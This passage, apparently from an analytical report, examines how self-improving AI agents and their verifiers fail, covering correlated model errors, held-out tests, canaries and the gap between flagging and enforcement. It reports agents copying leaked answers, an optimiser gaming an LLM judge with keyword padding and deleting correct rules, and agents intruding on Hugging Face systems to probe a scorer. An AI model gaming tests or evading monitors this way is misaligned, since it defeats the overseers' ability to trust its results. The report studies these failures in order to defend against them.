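In an early prototype, an optimiser rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, aiming to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the extraction code silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate promoted the broken prompt. A human discovered the problem in an audit.

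Rating every program 3 can score better on this measure than a useful judge does. Suppose the reference ratings for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the programs correctly but rates each one a point too high, so its average error is 1. Rating them all 3 gives an average error of 0.5 but no information about the programs. A harness that counted a missing rating as a failure would have prevented the mistake.

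In another case, agents reviewing contracts had access to a folder in which the harness had stored the results of earlier tests. They opened the stored results, found the expected answer for the current case and copied it. They scored 100 per cent on 47 cases, but only 68.1 per cent after the stored results and file tools were removed. The same thing happened on five other suites, where clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent. Some of the difference may come from losing the tools, because agents in one tool-free run initially timed out on four cases after their instructions told them to read a file. But the agents certainly copied answers, since one described doing so in its recorded reasoning.

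More capable agents may go much further to learn how a test works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the evaluation's scorer.

The optimiser could cheat without access to the answers. One of PROCTOR's judges compared an agent's explanation of a defect with a reference explanation, and sometimes failed correct explanations because they lacked a standard phrase. The optimiser exploited this by telling the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the agent's accuracy at finding defects did not change. The flaw that made the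 judge fail some good explanations also let bad ones pass.

A faulty label did more lasting damage. The software that converted human reviewers' decisions into test labels searched for a particular string and marked the contract as compliant if the string was missing. It therefore labelled one contract compliant even though the contract lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as an error. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt to eliminate this supposed error. The agent thus lost a correct rule that applied to every later contract, whereas in a one-off test the bad label would have affected the score on only one case.

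Errors that always point the same way are particularly dangerous because an optimiser can exploit them. Wahi's code judge consistently scored tidy code too high. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded its own errors, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Another program never released the memory it used, and a human expert gave it 1 for robustness, but the judge gave it 4 because it was well named and well organised. An optimiser rewarded by this judge would learn to tidy code before fixing it.

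### Six attempts to improve the judge

Wahi tried the obvious response, giving the judge better instructions, on the code-quality suite, which has 54 repositories with reference ratings. The table shows how often the judge's ratings matched the reference exactly and how far off they were on average.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
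| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for server code that leaks memory | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped, and it did not alter the rubric. A language model writes its output in order, so a judge that gives the score first writes a rationale to fit it. If the judge writes the rationale first, the score can depend on the reasoning. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than telling it what to value.

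The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The last round scored 9.3 percentage points higher than the fifth, but only 5.6 points higher than the original rubric, a difference of three repositories out of 54. Each figure comes from a single run. Human experts rated only 15 of the repositories, and a model calibrated on their ratings rated the rest, so the judge may have been tuned partly to match another model's ratings. Tuning on a small sample was also misleading, since one prompt matched the reference on 80 per cent of a 15-repository subset but on only 51.9 per cent of the full set.

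Wahi also proposes dividing the judge's job among four models. One would list the facts, one would defend the work, one would argue against it, and the last would decide. A confirmed serious fault would automatically cap the score, however persuasive the defence. This design has not been tested yet, and debate between models can increase their confidence without making them more accurate.

### Do the remedies work?

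PROCTOR's main protection against a misleading score is a set of held-out tests. The orchestrator divides the cases once, before any changes, and never shows the held-out cases to the models that write and grade patches. After each round it reads only the overall held-out pass rate. If the training score rises and the held-out pass rate does not, the orchestrator records a warning that the producer may be fitting the training cases.

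On the largest suite, the training score rose by 11.1 percentage points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi considers this the only defensible sign of real improvement. But the held-out group had only 19 cases, so its gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case. Seven of the ten suites had fewer than 20 cases, too few for PROCTOR to hold any back.

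Held-out tests also share any fault in the way the company makes its labels. If the labelling software marks contracts without tax clauses as compliant, it does so in both groups, and deleting the tax rules raises both scores. A judge that rewards certain words likewise does so in both groups. On the contract suites with free-form answers, a language model decides whether each case passes, so R depends on a judge. PROCTOR takes final authority away from the Teacher, but this second judge still strongly influences which patches survive.

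Another remedy came from a mistake in one of the 47 contract cases, which required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No agent that read the text honestly would do this, so passing the case exposed the agents that had copied stored answers. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and calls them canaries. If an agent scores 100 per cent, the system treats this as a sign of leaked answers and starts an audit before accepting any change.

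Canaries take little effort to set up, and they can reveal copying even when nobody knows how the answers leaked. But an agent that copies answers for a random half of the cases has an even chance of avoiding a single canary, and an agent that recognises the canary can fail it on purpose. Canaries also don't catch wrong labels or an agent that imitates a judge's vocabulary, since neither involves stolen answers.

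Over about 50 rounds, PROCTOR recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were patches that lowered the pass rate after the Teacher had approved them, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. Only the new test run caught these, which supports testing patches as well as reading them. Three other patches told the agent to use tools it should not have used. The remaining four are weaker evidence. Two broke the limit on examples because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three while the fixed check allowed one. Another was the placeholder prompt, which the gate had promoted before a human noticed the mistake. The last was the canary that someone had written by accident.

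Wahi acknowledges several remaining failures. The Teacher is a language-model judge and reads text written to persuade it. The Optimizer keeps the Teacher's objections between attempts, so a patch that passes on its third try may have improved or may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. The check for forbidden tool use recognises only the phrasings on its list. No fixed rule can distinguish a sound principle from a memorised answer. For example, an instruction to reject contracts longer than a certain term could be worded identically whether it came from company policy or from three test cases that happened to exceed that term.

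The report also has a single author, uses one family of models, describes private systems that outsiders can't inspect, and includes no control run without the protections. It is good evidence that these failures happen, because a single documented case is enough to show that, but much weaker evidence of how often they happen or how many PROCTOR prevents.

### Keeping verdicts out of training

A more drastic remedy is to stop some of the regulator's verdicts from influencing the producer. This matters most when developers train a model's weights, since training can adapt the model to a grader over very many attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to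 make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

The grader does not see the model's reasoning, because a separate monitor reads it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model which writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one which leaves it out. If the grader penalised that sentence, the model could raise its reward by dropping it and cheating anyway. Hiding the reasoning from the grader means that training puts no direct pressure on the model to disguise it. The monitor can still alert a human and pause the run.

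Hiding the reasoning does not remove all pressure to conceal. The same guidelines recommend penalising models that exploit their test environment. If a grader detects nine out of ten exploits, training discourages those nine and rewards the tenth, so the model may learn to use exploits that the grader misses. Leaving all exploits unpunished would avoid this, but training would then reward every exploit that raised the score. The guidelines therefore also recommend cleaning up the training tasks so that there are fewer exploits to find. They are early recommendations, not experimental results, and they cover only reinforcement learning, not models in use.

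Developers can also optimise against a monitor through the way they respond to its alarms. Suppose the monitor misses a misbehaving model 5 per cent of the time, and developers respond to every alarm by discarding the model and training another in the same way. If every attempt produces a misbehaving model, the chance that one gets past the monitor within 20 attempts is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). This process selects for a model that the monitor doesn't flag, even though the monitor's verdicts never entered the training data. To avoid this, developers need to find and fix the cause of an alarm before they train another model.

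## Which failures can the regulator not see?

A regulator can miss a bad change because it makes the same mistake as the producer, or because the evidence it sees would be the same whether the change was good or bad. Neither problem depends on the producer adapting to the regulator, so both can appear with the first proposal.

Suppose the invoicing agent makes errors on 20 per cent of its tasks. If the regulator misses 10 per cent of them, 2 per cent of all tasks end with an uncaught error (0.2 × 0.1). But if the regulator struggles with the same tasks as the producer, it might miss 60 per cent of the errors, and 12 per cent of all tasks would end with an uncaught error. A company that tests its regulator on planted faults could measure a miss rate of 10 per cent and still get 60 per cent in real use, because the planted faults may be unlike the producer's own errors. Including errors the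 producer has actually made makes the test more realistic.

### Separately written programs fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²).

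Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. A follow-up study, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describes the individual programs as extremely reliable. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this problem at the 99 per cent confidence level.

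In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed together, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Twenty-one programs failed on at least one input. Of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs came from two different agent systems.

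The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A regulator that made the same mistake would have approved these programs.

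Voting still helped, though less than the averages suggest. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three programs failed on 131. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and without it the average for a single program would be about 173. Of the possible groups of three, 68 per cent never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the individual programs. The other groups failed on about 416 inputs each, because a majority vote can't correct a fault that two of the three programs share.

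Independence also becomes harder to test as programs become more reliable. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion runs. Checking this would take tens of billions of runs. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures for software that must be extremely reliable.

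### Language models share errors too

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. In one public set of results, covering 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Pairs of models did so 60 per cent of the time. In another set, covering 349 models and questions with more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

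Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

A regulator that checks the producer's answers against its own will approve a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose such a regulator also gets the answer wrong on half of the producer's errors. If it gives the same wrong answer as the producer in 60 per cent of those cases, it approves 30 per cent of the producer's errors. If the two instead chose at random among three wrong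 options, it would approve about 17 per cent.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On their scale, 0 means that two models share no more errors than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. They tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks.

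They also looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together, and found one that uses file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with patterns in common compress well together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between the texts is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

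If two texts each compress to 1,000 bytes, the distance between them is 0.3 when the joined text compresses to 1,300 bytes and 0.9 when it compresses to 1,900. Tieman and Markou applied this measure to the models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, then removed the part of the distance that depended on how often each character appeared rather than on their order.

Shared error averaged 0.167 among the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. Similarity in the meaning of their answers made almost no difference (0.141 and 0.139). A company choosing a model for its regulator could therefore compare writing samples without first collecting thousands of errors. But the link was statistically clear on only four of the ten benchmarks taken separately, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts.

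Programs written by language models also tend to fail the same tests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to twelve models, using five languages and three styles of prompt. On average, 66 per cent of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The figure rose to 72 per cent for tests of extreme or unusual inputs, which are often the inputs a regulator most needs to get right. Some of this overlap may occur only because some tests are harder than others.

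A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell to 24 per cent when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so a second copy of a model told to be a "strict reviewer" will probably miss most of the faults that the first copy misses. Changing the model helps more, but the new model must also be good at finding faults. In Sion and April's experiment, GPT-5.5 caught no more faults than the builder's own tests.

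### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A regulator that shares none of the producer's mistakes may still have too few ways to respond. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described this limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and called it the law of requisite variety. In his account, a disturbance D threatens a system, a regulator chooses a response R, and the two together determine the outcome E. The law states that

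H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R),

where H is entropy, a measure of variety. For n equally likely possibilities, H is log₂ n bits. The regulator's aim is to keep the outcomes within a narrow range, and each bit of variety in its responses can remove at most one bit of variety from the outcomes.

Suppose there are eight equally likely disturbances and two responses. H(D) is 3 bits and H(R) is at most 1, so H(E) is at least 2 bits, which requires at least four different outcomes. Counting gives the same answer, because the regulator must use one of its responses for at least four of the disturbances, and each of those leads to a different outcome.

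Both the counting and the general proof rely on the assumption that, under any one response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. Once we know the response, this makes the outcome exactly as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(E|R) = H(D|R). Learning the response can reduce our uncertainty about the disturbance by at most H(R), so H(D|R) ≥ H(D) − H(R). H(E) ≥ H(E|R), because on average extra information never increases uncertainty.

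This assumption does not hold for a gate. Rejecting a proposal leaves the old instructions in place whatever the proposal contained, so one response deals with every bad change. Two verdicts are enough if the regulator can tell good changes from bad ones. The law applies more directly to repairs. If the invoicing agent can break in eight ways that each need a different repair, and the regulator can only restore the old file or restart the agent, some faults will remain.

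Evidence limits the regulator in the same way, because the regulator can respond differently only to disturbances it can tell apart. If it learns only whether the tests passed or failed, it has one bit of information about the disturbance. Even with a hundred possible repairs, it could not reduce Ashby's eight disturbances to fewer than four outcomes.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) defines a good regulator as one that makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. It proves that the simplest good regulators always respond to the same state of the system in the same way. This result is narrower than what the title suggests, which is that a regulator must understand what it regulates.

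Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a certain fault by restoring a file, which leads to outcome X, and sometimes by restarting the agent, which leads to outcome Y. If X is at least as common as Y overall, always restoring the file would make X more common and Y rarer, which lowers the entropy of the outcomes. A good regulator therefore never lets one state lead to different outcomes. If both responses lead to the same outcome, switching between them has no benefit, and a simpler regulator would always use the same one.

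The "model" in the title is only a rule that assigns a response to each state. It does not have to predict anything or represent the parts of the system. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response counts as a model, even if it ignores the system. Low entropy also does not mean success, since a regulator that makes every invoice wrong in the same way produces outcomes with an entropy of 0.

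The proof also allows the regulator's response to depend on the full state of the system. A real regulator sees only part of that state, so it has no basis for responding differently to two states that look identical to it.

### Updates that look identical to the verifier

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, call two updates verifier-equivalent if the system's existing verifier receives identical evidence about both. They found examples in a set of small simulated worlds for AI safety research. In one, an agent had to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt, and the verifier saw only the agent's reward and number of steps. Four versions of the agent's program reached the destination in five steps and earned a reward of 50, but two had a hidden safety score of 50 and the other two scored 0.

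Adjusting the verifier's threshold or confidence cannot separate these programs, because any fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input. The same problem could arise with the invoicing agent. One new instruction might make it run the payment tests on a copy of the company's database, while another might make it run them on the live database and leave false invoices behind. If the regulator receives only the result that every test passed in four minutes, it must accept both instructions or reject both.

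DoppelVet gives the regulator more evidence by finding something to compare the proposal with:

1. It generates alternatives to the proposed update and keeps those that give the existing verifier identical evidence.
2. It selects the alternative whose visible behaviour differs most from the proposal's.
3. It runs both updates from the same saved state, and a language model compares the records and rates how risky the proposal is. The model does this twice, with the order reversed, and DoppelVet averages the ratings.
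4. Ordinary code checks a set of fixed rules. The system then accepts the proposal, rejects it, or leaves everything unchanged if the comparison is unclear or no suitable alternative exists.

The researchers used the safety scores only to evaluate the method. They measured how often a verifier rated a random harmful update as riskier than a random safe one; guessing would give 0.5. Across nine models, comparing updates raised the average from 0.762 to 0.940 in the simulated worlds and from 0.681 to 0.826 on customer-service tasks.

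The strongest models gained almost nothing in the simulated worlds. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.994 to 0.996, because it could already recognise the harm from the record of one update alone. Comparison helped more on the customer-service tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.752 to 0.940. The practical benefit there was smaller. An agent using memories selected with DoppelVet broke company policy in 34 of 176 new conversations, compared with 40 when the memories were selected with the original verifier.

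A comparison shows only which update is riskier. If the proposal and the alternative both write false invoices to the live database, the regulator may see little difference between them. DoppelVet also works only on systems that can return to a saved state and run again.

### Small risks over many generations

Duan and colleagues also followed 464 starting programs through ten generations of updates in the simulated worlds, with monitoring and rollback switched off. Each accepted update became the starting point for the next generation. A run counted as degraded if any accepted version's hidden score fell below the starting program's.

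| How the system judged updates | Runs that accepted a harmful update | Degraded runs | Runs still degraded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing verifier | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| A model judging each update alone | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Four critics judging each update alone | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0.00% |

With DoppelVet, the number of degraded runs fell from 141 to two. Having a model read what each update did, without any comparison, was enough to get about two-thirds of that improvement.

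A fairly small risk in each generation can account for the original 30.39 per cent. If a run has the same chance q of degrading in every generation, independently of the others, its chance of getting through ten generations is (1 − q)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 1 − 0.3039 gives

q = 1 − 0.6961^(1/10) ≈ 0.036,

or about 3.6 per cent per generation. At that rate, about 84 per cent of runs would degrade within 50 generations. The same calculation for DoppelVet gives 0.043 per cent per generation and about 2 per cent of runs within 50.

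These longer projections could easily be too high, because the risk probably varied between programs. Harmful equivalents existed in only four of the six simulated worlds. If the most vulnerable programs had already degraded within ten generations, further generations would add few new cases.

Degradation was also often temporary. About three-quarters of the degraded runs under the existing verifier had recovered by the end, because later updates reversed the damage. But if an agent had sent false invoices before the run recovered, those updates would not undo that.

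### Passing every test

A regulator with better evidence still examines only the cases it tests. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) describes a loop that kept adding tests. A network verifier is a program that checks whether a computer network will keep working when, for example, a link fails. It needs an accurate model of how routers behave, which experts normally write by hand. The researchers had a coding agent extend the model instead, and compared the model's predictions with results from simulated or emulated routers. They sent every disagreement back to the agent to fix. A second agent read the repaired code and wrote new tests meant to break it.

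The researchers added three features in this way, using Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 in turn as the coding agent. For one feature, the original program failed 100 of the 316 starting tests, and the agents repaired it until it passed them all. In five of the six runs, later tests exposed further errors. Protogeros and colleagues describe passing the current tests as "a fixed point of repair, not of correctness". The agent stops making changes once no tests fail, whether or not the program is correct.

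One of the errors came from following the published standard. A router compares available routes on a list of criteria in a fixed order. The coding agents at first used the standard's order, but the real software used a different one. A test could reveal this only if two routes tied on every criterion before the point where the orders differed, which rarely happens by chance. A regulator that checked the code against the standard would have approved the mistake.

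All six runs ended with every test passed, after the second agent ran out of ideas for new tests. Errors may still have remained, and the tests measured accuracy but not other qualities such as speed. Two versions of one feature agreed on every result, but on a network of 18 routers, one answered a question in 0.16 seconds while the other had not finished after 20 minutes. After the researchers asked for a faster version and supplied a simple measure of size, the agent reduced the time to 0.4 seconds.

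Protogeros and colleagues suggest looking for gaps by changing one part of a program and rerunning the tests. If no result changes, the tests don't cover that part. The invoicing company could delete one line at a time from the instruction file and replay its protected cases. If deleting the line about foreign-currency refunds changes no result, no protected case covers that line, and a later edit could remove it unnoticed. This method finds rules that lack tests, but it can't find rules that are missing from the file.

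### Learning from what the verifier accepts

Over many rounds, a producer can also take on the regulator's mistakes. Researchers have studied this most closely in models that train on their own output after a verifier has removed examples it judges to be bad. This filtering can prevent model collapse. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on ten million unverified examples did worse than the model that had generated them, even though the generator had learned from only a fiftieth as much data. When a sufficiently accurate verifier filtered the examples, the model trained on them did better than the generator.

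Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked what happens when this process repeats. They analysed linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of numbers, θ, from noisy data. The verifier has its own idea of those numbers, centred on c, and accepts an example if it lies close enough to what c predicts. In each round, the current model generates examples, the verifier filters them, and the next model learns only from those that remain. The main theorem states that

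E‖θ(k) − c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ(0) − c‖² + noise,

where θ(k) is the estimate after k rounds, E is the expected value and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The noise term shrinks to zero if the number of verified examples per round grows without limit. The first term also shrinks to zero, so the model ends up at c, whether or not c is correct.

Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 9 and the verifier's centre is 12. If we ignore the noise and assume that each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 12, the estimate changes as follows:

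| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 11.02 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 11.68 | 1.68 |
| Limit | 12.00 | 2.00 |

The model improves quickly, passes the true value and ends up twice as far from it as when it started. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not change where the model ends up. The model settles on the true value only if the verifier is centred exactly on it.

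The proof that a model converges to its verifier's knowledge therefore applies to linear regression under these conditions, and the evidence from other models is weaker. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The generator improved and then levelled off at an error score of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. The verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images, so its selections gave the generator information that was missing from its own training data. With weaker verifiers, the generator levelled off earlier or got worse.

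A small language model that summarised news articles also improved for several rounds and then levelled off. The plateau in both experiments fits the theorem but does not show what the models were converging to. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that for language there may be no single correct model to compare with. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), a model trained on a constant amount of filtered data per round first improved and then got worse, which is closer to the example above.

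No one has proved a similar result for agents that edit their own instructions, but the same drift is plausible. Suppose the invoicing agent's regulator wrongly treats foreign-currency refunds as needing no second approval. It will tend to reject instructions that require one and accept those that don't. As the agent's instructions come to contain the same mistake, the regulator's acceptance rate will rise.

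## When is the regulator's verdict ignored, late or wrong?

A regulator can also fail at the last step, when its verdict should change what the system does. The harness may ignore a correct verdict or receive it too late, and a wrong verdict may block good work.

Safety engineers look for such failures with a method called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control and not just of individual parts. A controller issues control actions to a process, receives feedback from it and maintains a model of its state. In the invoicing company's system, the regulator and gate are the controller, the agent is the process, and the control actions are accepting, rejecting and rolling back changes. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent working inside an AI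 company. The method has four categories of unsafe control action:

| Unsafe control action | Coding agent in an AI company | Invoicing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The safety team does not shut down an agent that is producing harmful output | The regulator flags a bad instruction, but the harness saves it anyway |
| Wrongly given | The team shuts down an agent that is working normally | The regulator rejects a good instruction because its test is out of date |
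| Given at the wrong time | The team shuts the agent down after the harm is done | The regulator rejects an instruction that the agent has already used on 40 invoices |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | No example given | The harness stops watching a new instruction before the first foreign-currency refund arrives |

The last row has no example for the coding agent, probably because actions such as a shutdown happen at a single moment. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the company from public documents and used a language model to suggest how each failure might arise. Their results are therefore a list of things to check, without estimates of how likely each one is.

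### Flagged and carried out anyway

A regulator can detect a problem without triggering any action to control it. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) calls this the enforcement gap. Many agents review their own plans before acting. In the five frameworks that Wang examined, including AutoGen and LangChain, the software logs any safety flag from the review and then carries out the plan. The designers had added the review to improve the agent's work, so they never gave it a way to stop a plan.

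To measure the gap, Wang planted harmful steps in agents' plans. The auditor was the same in every run, but in some runs the harness only logged its flags, while in others any flag stopped the agent at once. The table shows how often the harmful step succeeded.

| Test | Flags only logged | Any flag stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled set, including open-weight models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| 200 tasks, five commercial models | 58.0% | 5.3% |
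| AgentDojo (a public security benchmark), three commercial models | 56.2% | 15.4% |

In the pooled set, the rule prevented about 78 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded (1 − 10.8/48.3). It also stopped an average of 1.6 per cent of harmless tasks.

Wang explains the result with two probabilities: p_d, the chance that the auditor detects a harmful step, and p_e, the chance that the harness then stops the agent. The paper claims that

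attack success ≥ 1 − p_d p_e.

With p_d at about 0.71, success should be close to 100 per cent when the harness ignores flags and at least 29 per cent when it obeys them. Both measured rates are well below these limits, so the formula can't be right as it stands. It leaves out attacks that fail without any intervention, for example because the agent abandons the task. If s is the chance that an attack succeeds when nothing stops it, a better formula is

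attack success = s(1 − p_d p_e).

In either version, a better auditor makes no difference if p_e is zero, which is Wang's main point. The invoicing company should therefore make its harness act on the regulator's verdicts before it pays for a more accurate regulator.

Some harmful steps succeeded even with the rule in force, often because the harness could not parse the verdict. With Grok-4.3, no attacks succeeded in a 50-task test, but 31.7 per cent succeeded in the 200-task test, where the model's flags did not follow the expected format. A harness can treat an unreadable verdict as a rejection. Rejecting a change to an instruction file does little harm, because the old version stays in use.

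Wang instead trained a small model to interpret unclear verdicts. It let through 0.71 per cent of attacks, compared with 15.0 per cent for fixed parsing rules. But when a verdict did not make clear what it applied to, the trained model stopped every harmless task.

Other attacks succeeded because the auditor missed them. Of ten open-weight models that Wang tested as auditors, the largest was the worst, and one less than a fifth of its size was among the best. Using an auditor from a different company did not help either. In a comparison of defences, 10.3 per cent of attacks succeeded with such an auditor and 4.5 per cent succeeded when agents audited themselves. However, all the successes against the outside auditors came from runs with GPT-5.5 as the agent. An attacker who could try several versions of an attack beat the best defence more than half the time.

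The paper is a single-author preprint, and language models judged whether each attack had succeeded, so the size of the drop is better evidence than the exact rates.

Even a low rate of false alarms can bring back the enforcement gap. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks, ten of which are dangerous. At the rates in the pooled test, the rule would stop about eight dangerous tasks and 160 harmless ones. An engineer who has to review 20 false alarms for every real one may start approving the stopped tasks without checking them. Carlucci and colleagues list this habit among the causes of missing control actions.

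### Correct work marked as wrong

Some false alarms come from faulty tests, like those that blocked correct programs in Sion and April's experiment, and others come from tests that used to be right. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with a program to verify the result of each task. In one calibration task, the agent had to import three images into darktable, a photo editor, give them all the same tag and rate each one.

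A language model that reviewed the agent's run marked all ten criteria as met, but the verifier marked four as failed, all concerning the tag. The verifier searched one database file for the tag's definition, but the current software stored definitions in another. The search produced an error because the table did not exist, and the verifier counted the error as a failure by the agent.

OpenComputer's score is the share of checks passed, so this run would score 0.6 instead of 1. Wei and colleagues suggest using such scores as rewards in training. An agent that never added the tag would also score 0.6, so training on this score would not reward tagging. If the training also rewarded short runs, it would teach the agent to skip the tag. An agent able to edit the database directly could score 1 by recreating the old table and putting the tag there, where darktable would not read it.

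An outdated test could mislead the invoicing agent in a similar way. Suppose the company moves its refund records to a new table, but the regulator's test still reads the old one. The regulator will reject instructions that record refunds correctly and accept one that writes them to the old table. After enough rejections, the producer will propose instructions for software that the company no longer uses. Unlike the tax labels that misled PROCTOR's optimiser, which were wrong from the start, this test was correct when the company wrote it. The company therefore needs to recheck the test whenever the software changes.

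A verifier can avoid some of this damage by reporting "could not check" separately from "failed". A missing table would then alert an engineer without lowering the agent's score.

Wei and colleagues looked for faulty verifiers by comparing their verdicts with a language model's on 450 simple tasks. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the verifier was at fault in 76. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76 within three attempts. On a separate set of 120 tasks, the repairs raised the verifiers' agreement with human judges from 85.2 to 94.1 per cent. The language model agreed with the humans on only 79 per cent of those tasks, so it is better suited to finding possible faults than to giving the final verdict. The comparison also can't reveal a fault when the verifier and the model make the same mistake.

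Wrong rejections also occur in established benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 23 of these verdicts (15.3 per cent) were wrong. In 16 cases the checker had rejected valid work, and in the other seven the task was impossible (for example, reading the battery level of a virtual machine that reported no battery). The study did not review any recorded successes, so it gives no estimate of how often the checkers accepted bad work.

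### How often does checking fail?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, give a broader count. They collected 1,642 traces (records of what the agents did) from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Three types, which together make up 23.5 per cent of the failures, involve verification:

| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
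| The system stops before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| Verification is missing or incomplete | 8.2% |
| Verification is incorrect | 9.1% |

Many of the systems had a verifier that checked the work only superficially. Adding a check against the task's overall objective raised task success by 15.6 per cent.

A language model labelled most of the traces, so these shares depend on how well its labels match those of human experts. Cemri and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

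κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

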